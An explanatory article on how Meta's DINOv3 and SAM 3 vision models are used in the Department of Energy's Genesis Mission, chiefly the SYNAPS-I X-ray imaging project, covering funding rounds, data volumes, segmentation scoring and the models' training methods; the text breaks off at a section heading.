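# Meta's AI models in the first wave of Genesis Mission projects

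## What Meta announced, and the background it assumes

On July 21, 2026, Meta, the company that owns Facebook and Instagram, published a post titled *How Meta's AI Models Are Powering the First Wave of Genesis Mission Projects*. The Genesis Mission is a US Department of Energy (DOE) programme to speed up science with AI. The post describes how scientists at DOE's national laboratories use two of Meta's vision models, DINOv3 and Segment Anything Model 3 (SAM 3), to turn X-ray scans into 3D images with the structures labelled. DINOv3 helps identify what each part of an image is, and SAM 3 draws the exact outlines.

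Meta names only one project, despite the plural "projects" in the title. This is SYNAPS-I (SYnergistic Neutron and Photon Science – Intelligence), which Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California runs with four other national laboratories. The headline result comes from research on how grapevines cope with drought. Researchers scan a stem several times as it dries, and someone then has to mark the water-carrying vessels in each 3D image. Meta says that this took an expert a month for each point in time and that the SYNAPS-I software now does it in about 15 minutes.

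Meta's post describes the use of its own products. Six days later, Meta published a similar piece, *Reimagining Independence*, on how its models help robotics researchers at the University of Pittsburgh. Meta's stake in the products probably affected what it included in the post, but is no reason to disbelieve the vine result. The post gives a figure for speed but none for accuracy, so readers cannot tell how many vessels the models miss. The only DOE official quoted, Genesis Mission director Darío Gil, praises SYNAPS-I as a whole and does not mention Meta's models.

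Johanna Nelson Weker of SLAC, one of the five laboratories, expects AI to cut the analysis of imaging data "from months to minutes", according to Stanford University's *How SLAC is powering America's AI science transformation* (2026). Lee, writing for the Berkeley X-ray facility that leads the project, describes the same change in the present tense. Both accounts come from participants, so they are weaker evidence than an outside test would be.

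### The Genesis Mission

President Donald Trump launched the programme on November 24, 2025 with Executive Order 14363, *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025). The order likens the effort to the Manhattan Project. It makes the Secretary of Energy responsible for carrying it out and the president's science adviser responsible for general leadership across agencies. The government plans to use its scientific datasets to train AI models for science and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate research work.

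The programme's best-known goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science and engineering within a decade. It appears in a Department of Energy (DOE) press release, *Energy Department Launches 'Genesis Mission' to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025), but not in the order issued the same day. Neither document defines productivity or gives a starting value for it. In October 2026 DOE announced an initiative in metascience, the study of how science itself works, to advance the doubling goal, according to its *The Energy Department is Ushering in a Golden Age of American Science* (2026). Saving a month of work on a vine stem clearly helps people who study vines, but no one can tell how much it adds towards a doubling of American science until DOE settles on a measure.

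At the centre of the programme is the American Science and Security Platform. Under the executive order, DOE must bring together in it:

- supercomputers and secure cloud computing
- AI models and agents, with tools for simulation and design
- scientific datasets, both open and proprietary
- equipment for automated experiments and manufacturing

The order gave DOE 270 days, until August 21, 2026, to try to show a first version at work on at least one national challenge. That summer DOE launched the American Science Cloud, a shared system that connects models, data and computers across the national laboratories, as reported in GovCIO Media's *More Agencies Join Genesis Mission to Further AI-Enabled Research*. (DOE's newer pages often have "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where older ones had "AI". The programme is the same.)

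For an X-ray facility, this means fairly mundane changes. Dylan McReynolds, who leads the data platforms programme at Berkeley's facility, gave Lee the example of an Agriculture Department scientist who scans samples in California, analyses them on a computer in Illinois and shares the results with other agricultural researchers. SYNAPS-I used to depend on an outside company to move files between sites, but it now has its own file-transfer service and a scheduler that starts the computing jobs. McReynolds concedes that the team could do all of this before. The gain so far is that the facilities share one set of tools, which makes it easier to exchange models and keep the system running. A further step, not yet taken when he spoke, is to keep trained models loaded on DOE's computers so that they don't have to be reloaded for every new dataset.

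By October 2026, DOE counted 297 projects in the first-year portfolio. The order is subject to congressional appropriations, and Wilkinson (2026) reported in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funking* that Gil was pressing Congress for more money in November. Zhang (2026) wrote in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* that Gil also rejected reports that the office was diverting research funds to Genesis.

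### Why the facilities have a data backlog

SYNAPS-I works at user facilities, which are large government instruments that outside scientists can apply to use. Several of them are synchrotrons, rings in which electrons circulate at nearly the speed of light and give off intense X-rays. The one at Berkeley, the Advanced Light Source, is about the size of a football field. The X-rays leave the ring along beamlines, experimental stations each with its own optics, sample holder and detector. Other facilities do comparable work with beams of neutrons. Visiting teams often have only a few days at a beamline.

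Meta gives two figures for the backlog. DOE's light and neutron sources produce tens of petabytes of data a year (a petabyte is a million gigabytes), and detectors have gone from one image every six seconds to 100,000 images a second, a factor of 600,000. Meta does not name the instruments behind the second figure, which probably compares a slow detector of the past with the fastest of today. The figure is therefore not a reliable guide to the speed-up at a typical beamline.

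It is credible as an upper end, though. According to *Lossy Compression of Scientific Data* (2025), SLAC planned to install 16-megapixel detectors that record 35,000 images a second, or about one terabyte (a thousand gigabytes) every second from a single experimental station. At that rate, one detector would fill ten petabytes in under three hours. No facility can afford to store all of that data, so software has to shrink it as it arrives. The yearly total therefore depends on what the facilities choose to run and keep, as well as on what the detectors could deliver.

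A brighter beam needs less time to make a usable picture, so an experiment can take more pictures and follow faster processes. A recent upgrade made beams up to 500 times brighter at the Advanced Photon Source, the synchrotron at Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago. Argonne's *Data analysis at the speed of light source experiments* quotes a regular user who recalls that around 2015 the fastest events that could be studied lasted milliseconds. Experiments can now follow events that last microseconds, and a run can collect 10,000 frames in less than a second. The facility's local computers cannot handle this volume of data.

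Much of the growth in data is still to come. *Integrated Research Infrastructure* (2024), an Argonne text published by insideHPC, put the Advanced Photon Source's output at about 5 petabytes a year before its upgrade and 100 to 200 afterwards. Alexander Hexemer, who leads SYNAPS-I, and colleagues from the other light sources, including Schwarz, forecast in the slides *Office of Science Data Management and Sharing Plan requirements* that DOE's light sources would reach an exabyte, or 1,000 petabytes, a year within five years. Meta's figure for 2026 also covers the neutron sources, yet it is lower than Argonne's forecast for one synchrotron. The most likely reason is that the increase will be gradual. *Argonne's upgraded X-ray source being linked with nation's top supercomputers*, published by the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility after the upgrade, describes growth of up to a hundredfold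 over the next decade, as new beamlines and instruments come into use.

The trend also appears outside the United States. At PETRA III, a synchrotron in Hamburg, the volume of data on the main storage system has doubled about every two years, according to *Lossless Compression Performance for PETRA III Datasets* (2026). At that pace, the volume would grow 32-fold in ten years.

People also have to make sense of the images, which takes more than storage and computing power. Hexemer and colleagues warned of a growing divide among users because few groups could manage and process their own data, and hundreds of types of experiment each needed their own software. A person spending one second on each image would need nearly 1,600 years to view the archive that SYNAPS-I can draw on, which already holds 50 billion images, according to ASNT's *Real-Time AI Transforming Large-Scale Imaging at National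 Labs*.

Slow analysis also wastes time at the beamline. Brian Carrick, a chemist at MIT, told Argonne that in earlier attempts to measure soft, self-healing materials, the X-rays had damaged some samples and the signal from others was too weak. The team could not analyse the data at the beamline, so it could not fix these problems during the visit. On a later visit, the team got results in under three minutes and adjusted the exposure on the spot. Tomography, the method used for the vine images, has the same problem. Its beamlines can produce terabytes in a day, and *From Reconstruction to Interpretation* (2026) argues that near-immediate analysis would save time now lost to unusable data.

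Argonne solved Carrick's problem with automatic file transfer and a reserved share of a supercomputer. The published account doesn't mention a vision model. Fast computers are enough when the analysis is a fixed calculation, but not when somebody has to look at an image and decide what is in it. Meta's models address that second part of the backlog.

### Segmentation, and the models that do it

Segmentation means marking which pixels of an image belong to which structure. The vine images come from micro-CT, in which a computer combines many X-ray pictures from different angles into one 3D image with details down to thousandths of a millimetre. The image is made up of small cubes, or voxels, each with a shade of grey. Only shade and shape distinguish a vessel from the wood around it. After segmentation, every voxel has a label, and a researcher can count the vessels, measure them and compare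 one scan with the next. Berkeley Lab's *how a machine learning pipeline could accelerate innovation* (2026) gives the example of a battery material, which can contain millions of grains and particles that are slow to identify by hand.

DINOv3 and SAM 3 are foundation models, trained once on a large and varied collection of data so that others can adapt them to many tasks. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (*DINOv3*, 2026) trained DINOv3 with self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from images without human labels. This matters in a field where labeling takes an expert weeks.

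But the two models learned mainly from ordinary pictures, and a grey cross-section of a stem is unlike most of those. Hexemer told Berkeley Lab in February 2026 that segmentation models for everyday objects "don't work well for scientific data". The usual remedy is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of images from the field in question. Training adjusts a model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its output, and fine-tuning starts from the values produced by the first training. Meta reports that the SYNAPS-I team fine-tuned both of its models on images from DOE beamlines. The software that labels the vine stems therefore differs somewhat from what Meta released, and the laboratories deserve part of the credit for the result.

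A laboratory can fine-tune a model on its own computers only if it has the model's parameters, also called weights. A model has open weights when its developer offers them for download under a licence. Anyone can download SAM 3, for instance, from Meta's *facebook/sam3* page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face after agreeing to share contact details. The page lists the licence as "other", the site's label for terms outside its standard list. Meta calls both models "open source" and stresses that laboratories can run them without sending unpublished data to an outside company.

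### How to score a segmentation

Researchers test a segmentation by comparing it with a reference, usually one an expert drew by hand. The share of pixels labeled correctly is a misleading score when the structure is small. If a vessel covers 100 pixels of a 10,000-pixel image, a model that finds no vessel still labels 99% of the pixels correctly.

Two other measures avoid this by leaving out the background that both sides agree on. Call the model's region A and the reference region B. Intersection over union, or IoU, is the area that the two share divided by the area that they cover together:

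IoU = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The Dice score is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas:

Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

IoU and Dice scores both run from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for a perfect match. If two regions of 100 pixels each share 80, they cover 120 pixels together, since each has 20 that the other lacks. The IoU is 80/120 = 0.67, and the Dice score is 160/200 = 0.80. The calculation is the same for 3D images, with voxels in place of pixels.

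The same outline therefore has an IoU of 0.67 and a Dice score of 0.80. Dice is always higher than IoU except at 0 and 1, where they are equal, so a Dice score from one study can't be compared with an IoU from another until one of them is converted (Dice = 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU)). Both scores also depend on the size of the region. The two regions in the example could be squares of 10 by 10 pixels, one of them shifted sideways by two pixels. If the squares were 100 by 100 pixels, the same shift would give an IoU of 0.96. An error of a given width therefore lowers the score far more on a thin vessel than on a large grain, and a low score on fine structures may reflect a border that is off by a pixel or two, in the model's outline or in the expert's.

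## Which Genesis projects use Meta's models

SYNAPS-I is the only project that Meta names. It is not among the projects that DOE presented as the first of the Genesis Mission on July 22, 2026, the day after Meta's post. The national laboratories had started SYNAPS-I months earlier, under a different round of funding.

### What "first wave" means

Meta does not define the phrase. Neither SYNAPS-I nor its leader, Alexander Hexemer, appears in the Department of Energy's *GM RFA Awards List* (2026), which has an entry for each of the 278 projects covered by the department's July 22 announcement, *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). Because of the timing, anyone who saw both Meta's text and the announcement could take SYNAPS-I for one of the 278.

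SYNAPS-I is older than the competition that produced that list. In February 2026 Berkeley Lab described it as part of the Transformational AI Models Consortium, or ModCon, a group of teams that build AI models with DOE's data and facilities. Another ModCon team, Prometheus, applies AI to nuclear power and, according to Idaho National Laboratory, began as a "seed model team". Meta also describes Genesis as growing from seed projects into full programmes. The "first wave" therefore probably refers to these seed projects, which the laboratories had started before DOE picked the 278.

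DOE chose the 278 projects through a merit review of competing proposals. SYNAPS-I did not join Genesis that way, so readers of the post can't take the July awards as a judgement on Meta's models, good or bad.

### The funding rounds

In December 2025, the Department of Energy put more than $320 million into ModCon, the American Science Cloud, 14 robotics and automation projects, and 37 awards for preparing data and developing AI models, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Advances Investments in AI for Science* (2025). The announcement gives only the total, not the amount SYNAPS-I received.

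The competition followed on March 17, 2026, when the Department of Energy (DOE) invited teams from national laboratories, companies and universities to apply for $293 million in awards. A Phase I award pays $500,000 to $750,000 for nine months of work, and a Phase II award pays $6 million to $15 million over three years. According to Penn State, which leads three Phase I projects, DOE wants projects in this phase to test whether AI speeds up discovery or improves predictions in a given field.

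Phase I teams can compete for Phase II funding later. Projects that don't get it will end, according to the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission RFA FAQs* (2026). The request for applications, the Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission* (2026), sets December 17, 2026 as the deadline for their Phase II bids. That is less than five months after DOE selected the teams, so they have to apply for three more years of funding before their nine-month Phase I projects end.

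National laboratories lead fewer than a third of the 278 awards, and universities lead most of the rest:

| Type of institution | Awards led | Institutions taking part |
|---|---|---|
| National laboratories | 87 | 16 |
| Universities | 168 | 142 |
| Companies | 19 | 157 |
| Nonprofit organisations | 4 | 13 |
| Other | 0 | 14 |
| Total | 278 | 342 |

Companies are the largest group of participants but lead only 7% of the awards. They usually join a team run by a university or laboratory. The Department of Energy warned that selection did not commit it to pay, because it still had to negotiate terms with each team and could withdraw.

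Prometheus has by far the largest award of the 278 projects. Idaho National Laboratory's *Genesis Mission funds AI innovation to speed up safe, affordable nuclear energy* (2026) puts it at $60 million over three years, four times the advertised maximum for Phase II. Nuclear Engineering International reported that Prometheus was also the first project to receive a Phase II award. If the other 277 are all Phase I awards of the advertised size, they total between $139 million and $208 million, and the July selections stay within the $293 million.

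That changed in October, when DOE added 12 Phase II awards worth $159 million and six Phase I awards, according to its announcement, *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). On the same assumption, the selected awards now come to at least $360 million. This is probably because DOE will pay for the three-year projects partly out of later budgets. Idaho's laboratory says the money for Prometheus is subject to appropriations.

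DOE's first-year total of 297 projects also doesn't add up, since 278 and 18 make 296. Prometheus is already among the 278, so it doesn't explain the difference unless DOE counted it twice. The difference is too small to affect anything else here.

### Whether SYNAPS-I has won a further award

A seed project can later win a larger award, as Prometheus did. In June 2026 Stanford University listed SYNAPS-I with two other projects already under way: MOAT, on the operation and design of particle accelerators, and AXESS, on microchips for extreme conditions. The names MOAT and AXESS appear again among the Phase II awards of October. Dimosthenis Sokaras, a SLAC scientist who works on an earlier Genesis project on catalysts, also leads a new catalysis project that DOE announced in October.

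SYNAPS-I has probably not won a similar award. It has no Phase I award, since it is not in Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Complete List of Brookhaven Lab Genesis Mission Phase I Projects* (2026). Brookhaven is one of the five SYNAPS-I laboratories, and its list includes projects that other institutions lead and those added in October. A Phase II award is harder to rule out, but at least nine of the twelve October awards went to other projects. In its account of those awards, SLAC (2026) gives quantum materials, microelectronics, bioscience and fusion as examples of its multi-year work, and does not mention X-ray imaging.

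The lack of a new award would not mean DOE is unhappy with the project. Hexemer's team may not have applied, and Berkeley Lab spoke in February of building the software over the next few years, so the original funding may not have run out yet. The December deadline is for teams that hold Phase I awards, but those teams may bring in outside researchers, so members of SYNAPS-I could still join another team's bid.

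### How SYNAPS-I is organised

Hexemer is a senior scientist at the Advanced Light Source, the Berkeley synchrotron. The project has 60 researchers at five laboratories, which contribute both the instruments that produce the images and the supercomputers that analyse them. Berkeley Lab names these facilities:

| Laboratory | X-ray and neutron sources | Computing centre |
|---|---|---|
| Berkeley | Advanced Light Source | National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center |
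| Argonne | Advanced Photon Source | Argonne Leadership Computing Facility |
| Brookhaven | National Synchrotron Light Source II | None named |
| Oak Ridge | Spallation Neutron Source | Oak Ridge Leadership Computing Facility |
| SLAC | Linac Coherent Light Source; Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Lightsource | None named |

Berkeley Lab refers to seven user facilities with X-ray and neutron instruments, but the table has six. The seventh may be Argonne's Center for Nanoscale Materials, which shares a beamline with the Advanced Photon Source and has staff on the SYNAPS-I team.

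Berkeley Lab also calls SYNAPS-I a public-private partnership with companies from AI, materials, pharmaceuticals and energy. Its announcement does not name the companies, so it is unclear whether Meta is a partner in the project or only developed two models that the team downloaded.

The laboratories confirm that they use the models. The Advanced Light Source reports that SAM 3 and DINOv3 let its team do all its fine-tuning in-house, on secure government systems. The two-sentence notice makes the same points as Meta's post, so it adds the facility's endorsement but no new evidence about performance.

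It is less clear how many of the project's 60 researchers and five laboratories use Meta's models. The only demonstration that Meta describes used scans from Berkeley. At SLAC, researchers are building a "one-click" system that produces 3D images of materials such as battery cathodes at the X-ray experiment, so that users can leave with results ready to publish. This task resembles the vine work, so the project would have good reason to reuse the same models, but Stanford's account does not name the models that SLAC uses.

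The team also plans to train its own model, which will have on the order of a billion parameters, handle several types of data and learn from more than 100 beamlines, according to the American Society for Nondestructive Testing (ASNT). Mathew Cherukara of Argonne hopes that SYNAPS-I will eventually suggest hypotheses and detect subtle correlations, as a kind of partner for scientists. DINOv3 and SAM 3 are used for the much narrower task of outlining. It is unclear from the published plans whether a model trained on X-ray and neutron data from the start would eventually replace them or whether the team would still use them for that task.

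### Ptychography, the strand without Meta's models

SYNAPS-I has two technical strands, segmentation and ptychography. Ptychography is a form of X-ray microscopy that needs no lens to form the image. The instrument moves a beam across the sample in small steps, so that each illuminated spot overlaps with its neighbours. At each step, a detector records a diffraction pattern, which shows how the X-rays scattered from that spot. The pattern looks nothing like the sample, so a computer has to search for an image that fits all of the patterns at once. The overlaps make this possible because the same piece of material has to fit several patterns.

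This method can show details finer than the beam itself. More than a decade ago, researchers at the Advanced Light Source used it to image 5-nanometre structures in lithium iron phosphate, a battery material. That is 200 times smaller than a micrometre, the scale at which micro-CT works. Scientists use such images to study how defects form as the material changes, but reconstructing the images takes a great deal of computing.

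Argonne ran the first tests of the AI approach to this problem. Aileen Luo is the lead developer of the model, which has the physics of the measurement built in. Emon Dey, another team member, told ASNT that this gives the AI the same knowledge a scientist would use and makes it more accurate and efficient. Meta's DINOv3 and SAM 3 differ in both approach and task. They learned from ordinary pictures, and they start from the kind of finished image that ptychography has to produce.

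Argonne tested the full ptychography workflow on microelectronics and quantum samples at the beamline that the Advanced Photon Source shares with the Center for Nanoscale Materials. The software processed 1.3 terabytes of data on a single GPU, the type of chip that runs most AI models, and showed images during the measurement. ASNT reports that a comparable experiment without AI would take about 2,500 GPU-hours, which is more than three months on one GPU.

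The saving is probably large, but its exact size can't be calculated from these figures because ASNT does not say how long the test lasted. The comparison also leaves out the further refinement done at Argonne's supercomputing centre, where the team sent the saved data after producing images at the beamline.

The claims about quality need more support. ASNT reports ten times the resolution and contrast of similar experiments without AI, at 100 times the speed. Fast software usually gives up some quality, so a tenfold gain in resolution would be remarkable. Reconstructing the same data with both methods and comparing the results would be a convincing test, but ASNT does not describe one. A model of this kind can also produce a sharp image that is wrong in places, which would be a problem for manufacturers looking for defects in chips, one of the uses Argonne has in mind. Argonne thinks the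 software could eventually support ten beamlines at the Advanced Photon Source and many more elsewhere.

ASNT and Berkeley Lab both describe the ptychography work without mentioning Meta, and Meta's post does not mention ptychography. Researchers could use Meta's models to label what is in the finished images, but none of the three sources describes this. Meta quotes Gil praising SYNAPS-I for analysing data as instruments produce it, which fits the Argonne test at least as well as the vine images.

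### Other possible users

Other Genesis teams may well use Meta's models without any public record, since scientists often leave such details out of short project descriptions. Stanford's overview of about a dozen Genesis projects at SLAC names no company's AI model, even for SYNAPS-I. No title on DOE's award list names a Meta model, but few titles name any existing model.

A general vision model would be a natural starting point for several of the 278 projects. Of the 13 that Berkeley Lab leads, one will use computer vision to digitise old geological maps and so help find safe sites for nuclear waste. Another, HERALD, will scan historical documents and engineering diagrams for sensitive nuclear information, so that experts can review them faster before release. The project closest to SYNAPS-I is a University of Michigan one on the Department of Energy list. It aims to reconstruct and interpret,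 in real time, 3D X-ray images of materials under stress. These teams could start from DINOv3 or SAM 3, from another developer's model, or from one of their own.

Meta's releases also include the Llama language models and, for chemistry, the OMol25 dataset and the UMA models, which predict how atoms and molecules behave. Many of the winning projects are on catalysts, battery materials and the separation of rare earths, where these chemistry tools could be useful. The winning teams will get access to industry partners' AI models and software through DOE's platform. DOE did not name those partners in its July announcement.

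## How DINOv3 and SAM 3 work

DINOv3 takes an image and returns a list of numbers for each small square of it. Squares that show similar things get similar numbers, but the model doesn't name or outline those things. SAM 3 takes an image and a request, such as a phrase or a click, and returns outlines of the requested objects.

Meta released DINOv3 in August 2025 and SAM 3 in November 2025. DINOv3 still appears to be the newest model in its line. Siméoni and colleagues published the journal version of the DINOv3 paper in April 2026. Meta updated SAM 3 to version 3.1 on March 27, 2026, mainly to make it faster on video. Meta's July post on SYNAPS-I mentions SAM 3 but not the update.

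### From pixels to features

The main DINOv3 models are vision transformers, networks that treat an image as a sequence of small square patches. Each patch is 16 by 16 pixels, so a 256-by-256-pixel image has 256 patches. The network converts each patch into a vector, or list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of blocks. The largest model uses vectors of 4,096 numbers and has 40 blocks.

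In each block, a step called self-attention adds information to each vector from the others, giving more weight to those the network scores as relevant. Each patch's vector therefore comes to depend on the patch's surroundings. This is useful in a micro-CT slice, where the tissue around a dark disc helps to show whether it is an empty vessel or the end of a crack.

The model's features are the vectors that the last block outputs. There is one for each patch and one, called the class token, for the whole image. Four more vectors, called register tokens, don't correspond to any part of the image. The network uses them to store intermediate results, which makes the patch features cleaner.

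Class tokens are useful for classifying whole images. Segmentation and other "dense" tasks, which require an output for every part of the image, depend on the patch features. A model can be good at one kind of task and poor at the other, and this caused the main difficulty in training DINOv3.

### Self-distillation

The form of self-supervised learning behind DINOv3 is called self-distillation. It uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. One training step goes as follows:

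1. The software cuts ten crops from an image: two large ones, 256 pixels on a side, and eight small ones, 112 pixels on a side.
2. The student processes all ten crops, with some patches of the large ones masked. The teacher processes only the large ones, with nothing masked.
3. Each network turns its output into probabilities over a long list of prototypes. These are categories that emerge during training and have no names.
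4. The software compares the two sets of probabilities and adjusts the student's parameters to bring its answers closer to the teacher's.
5. The teacher's parameters then move slightly towards the student's.

The comparison in step 4 uses cross-entropy, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts another. For one pair of crops, with p_T(k) and p_S(k) as the probabilities that teacher and student give to prototype k, the loss is:

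L_DINO = − Σₖ p_T(k) log p_S(k)

Suppose there are only two prototypes, and the teacher assigns them probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the student assigns 0.5 to each, the loss is 0.69. If it also assigns 0.8 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.50, the lowest possible value for those teacher probabilities. DINOv3 uses about 256,000 prototypes for this comparison.

The student often receives only a small crop of the image, so it can match the teacher's output only if its features encode what the crop is part of. For example, its output for a patch of fur must be close to the teacher's output for the whole dog.

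L_DINO compares whole crops. A second loss, L_iBOT, makes the same comparison for each masked patch, using a separate set of prototypes. The student must predict the teacher's output for the masked patch from the visible patches, which trains the patch features directly.

The teacher needs no training of its own, since it is a running average of past versions of the student:

θ_T ← m θ_T + (1 − m) θ_S

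Here θ_T and θ_S are the parameters of the teacher and student, and m is a constant just below 1. If m is 0.999, each step moves the teacher a thousandth of the way towards the student. Averaging smooths out the student's fluctuations, so the teacher, which serves as the student's target, is steadier than the student.

There is an easy way to cheat at this task. Both networks could assign every image to the same prototype, and they would then agree perfectly while learning nothing. To prevent this, the software rescales the teacher's probabilities so that each batch of images spreads over many prototypes. A third term, L_Koleo, pushes the features of different images apart. The full loss for the main phase of training is:

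L = L_DINO + L_iBOT + 0.1 × L_Koleo

Most of the training images came from Instagram. Meta started with about 17 billion images from public posts, grouped them by visual similarity and sampled the groups evenly, which left 1.689 billion. It also added some established research collections and images that resemble those in such collections. In shorter trial runs, a model trained on this mixture identified 87.0% of the species in a test of plant and animal photographs, compared with 70.1% for one trained on unfiltered images.

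The main phase of training ran for a million steps of 4,096 images each. It took 61,440 chip-hours on Nvidia H100s, or ten days on the 256 chips Meta used. A national laboratory could manage such a run, but Meta estimates that the whole project, with all its experiments, took about 9 million chip-hours, nearly 150 times as much. By downloading the finished model, the laboratories avoid the computing needed to find out how to train it.

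### Why patch features degrade, and how Gram anchoring prevents it

Siméoni and colleagues found that during long training runs, DINO-type models with more than about 300 million parameters got better at classifying whole images but worse at segmentation. In their largest model, segmentation performance peaked after roughly 200,000 steps and later fell below its early level, while classification kept improving.

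To find the cause, the researchers picked one patch and measured how similar its vector was to every other patch's. After 200,000 training steps, the similar patches lay together on the same object. After 600,000, many unrelated patches also scored as similar, and the patch vectors had moved closer to the class token. The image-level loss had probably come to dominate training. This loss rewards information about the whole image, and the more of that information a patch vector carries, the less it carries about its own location. The evidence for this explanation is a correlation, but the remedy based on it worked.

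The remedy, Gram anchoring, preserves the similarities between patches and leaves the vectors themselves free to change. It takes an earlier version of the teacher, from before the decline, as a reference. For an image with P patches, X_S is the table of the student's patch vectors, one per row, each scaled to length 1. X_G is the same table for the reference model. Multiplying a table by its own transpose gives the Gram matrix, a P × P grid with the similarity of every pair of patches. The loss is the sum of the squared differences between the two grids:

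L_Gram = ‖ X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ ‖²

If the similarity between a patch of vessel and a patch of wood was 0.2 in the reference model and is now 0.6 in the student, the pair adds (0.6 − 0.2)² = 0.16 to the loss twice, because each pair appears twice in the grid. If all the vectors rotate together, their similarities stay the same and the loss is zero. The student can therefore keep learning about whole images as long as it keeps vessel patches distinct from wood patches.

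Meta added this loss only after the first million steps, when the patch features were already poor. The features recovered within about 10,000 steps of the change. Meta improved the results further by running the reference model on images at twice the resolution and averaging its features down to the normal grid. On ADE20k, which tests how well models label everyday scenes with 150 categories, Gram anchoring raised the score from 50.3 to 53.6, and the higher resolution raised it to 55.7. Accuracy at classifying whole images fell only slightly, from 88.2% to 88.0%.

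Other researchers have since used the method. *HERO* (2026) describes a model for microscope images of tumour tissue, trained for a further 20,000 steps with Gram anchoring after its main phase. All of its training took about ten days on 32 A100 chips, an older type, so researchers in a specialised field can use this method on their own images without Meta's budget.

*The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026) compared standard Gram anchoring with a variant that uses a different reference model, and found less uniform benefits. In a mid-sized network, the variant made it much easier to match the same point in two views of an object. In a larger network, it did not do so consistently, though it helped the deeper layers keep information about appearance. This limitation follows from the formula, which compares patches only within one view and so does not require a structure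 to have the same features in two views or in two neighbouring slices of a scan.

### The sizes of DINOv3 and its results

The largest DINOv3 model has 6.7 billion parameters. Meta used it as a fixed teacher to train a family of smaller ones, which most users are more likely to run. The table gives the computation needed for an image of 512 by 512 pixels, in billions of operations, and the ADE20k score:

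| Model | Parameters | Computation per image | ADE20k score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 21 million | 63 | 47.0 |
| ViT-B | 86 million | 216 | 51.8 |
| ViT-L | 300 million | 721 | 54.9 |
| ViT-H+ | 840 million | 1,903 | 54.8 |
| ViT-7B | 6.7 billion | 14,515 | 55.9 |

ViT-L scores within a point of the largest model with a twentieth of the computation. It would be the obvious choice for a facility that has to process thousands of slices during an experiment. Meta's post does not specify which size SYNAPS-I uses.

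The scores are mean IoU, the average over all categories, on a scale of 0 to 100. They come from a deliberately simple test called linear probing. The researchers keep the model frozen, so that its parameters cannot change, and train only a single layer that turns each patch's features into a category. A high score means that the features already separate the categories well. On three segmentation datasets, DINOv3 did better than every other model in the comparison:

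| Model | ADE20k (everyday scenes) | Cityscapes (streets) | VOC (common objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 55.9 | 81.1 | 86.6 |
| AM-RADIOv2.5 | 53.0 | 78.4 | 85.4 |
| DINOv2 | 49.5 | 75.6 | 83.1 |
| PEspatial | 49.3 | 73.2 | 82.7 |
| SigLIP 2 | 42.7 | 64.8 | 72.7 |

SigLIP 2 learned from images with captions, which describe what is in a picture but seldom where it is. This probably explains SigLIP 2's low scores here. It is slightly better at classifying whole images, scoring 89.1% on ImageNet against 88.4% for DINOv3. AM-RADIO and PEspatial both learned partly from earlier Segment Anything models, and so indirectly from outlines drawn by people. DINOv3 scored higher than both without using such outlines.

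The lead shrinks when researchers build a full segmentation system on top of the features. With a large trained decoder, DINOv3 scored 63.0 on ADE20k, matching the best earlier system. In object detection on the COCO dataset, it scored 66.1, against 66.0 for the next-best system. The competing systems retrained their whole network for the task, while DINOv3 stayed frozen, so one pass through it can serve several tasks.

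These are Meta's own measurements. The Decoder's *Meta makes its state-of-the-art DINOv3 image analysis model available for commercial projects* points out that, even by Meta's figures, DINOv3 improves less on DINOv2 than DINOv2 did on the original DINO.

### Asking SAM 3 for an outline

The first two Segment Anything models, from 2023 and 2024, worked with visual prompts. A user clicks on an object or draws a box around it, and the model returns a mask, the set of pixels that belong to that object. Each prompt yields one object, so outlining 300 vessels would take at least 300 prompts.

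*SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) added prompts that specify a kind of thing. The user can type a short noun phrase, such as "striped cat", and the model outlines every striped cat in the image. The user can also draw a box around one example, and the model looks for everything like it. Marking a box as a negative example tells the model to exclude similar things. Users can combine phrases and examples, and can still click on a single mask to correct it.

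Examples help most when the phrase alone doesn't work well. When a simulated user repeatedly boxed objects that the model had missed or wrongly included, three boxes raised its score by 21.6 points on a 100-point scale. The score stopped improving after about four boxes because the model was by then finding the right objects, and the remaining errors were in their outlines, which more examples can't fix.

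SAM 3 handles simple phrases made up of a noun with one or two attributes, but not "the vessels that emptied since the last scan". A language model can break a complicated request into simple phrases, pass them to SAM 3 and check the masks it returns.

### From image to masks

SAM 3 has about 850 million parameters. Most of them are in two encoders, one for images (450 million) and one for text (300 million). Meta first trained the pair on 5.4 billion images with captions, so that a picture of a dog and the word "dog" produce similar vectors. The path from prompt to mask has four stages:

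1. The image encoder turns the picture into features, patch by patch, much as DINOv3 does. The text encoder does the same for the phrase, and a small extra network encodes any example boxes.
2. A fusion encoder combines the two. The image features take in information from the prompt, so that patches relevant to "dog" stand out.
3. A decoder works with 200 object queries, vectors that each search for one object. Every query returns a box and a score for how well its contents match the prompt.
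4. A mask head turns each successful query into a mask. It also produces a single map that marks every matching pixel, without separating one object from the next.

*CoCo-SAM3* (2026) writes the last step in symbols. For a phrase s, the model computes a number a_s(x) at each pixel x, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1:

P_s(x) = σ(a_s(x))

The mask consists of the pixels where this probability is high enough.

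The whole process takes 30 milliseconds for an image with more than 100 objects on an Nvidia H200 chip. At that speed, one chip could get through 2,000 slices a minute.

Meta didn't use its own DINO features for the first stage of SAM 3. Carion and colleagues tried DINOv2, and it scored 35.3 on their main test, against 43.2 for the encoder they chose. Much of the gap arose because DINOv2's features have no built-in link to words, so the researchers had to pair DINOv2 with a text encoder it had not trained with. When they also paired the chosen image encoder with a text encoder it had not trained with, its score fell to 38.1, which suggests that DINOv2's features are not much worse for this purpose.

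### Deciding whether the thing is there at all

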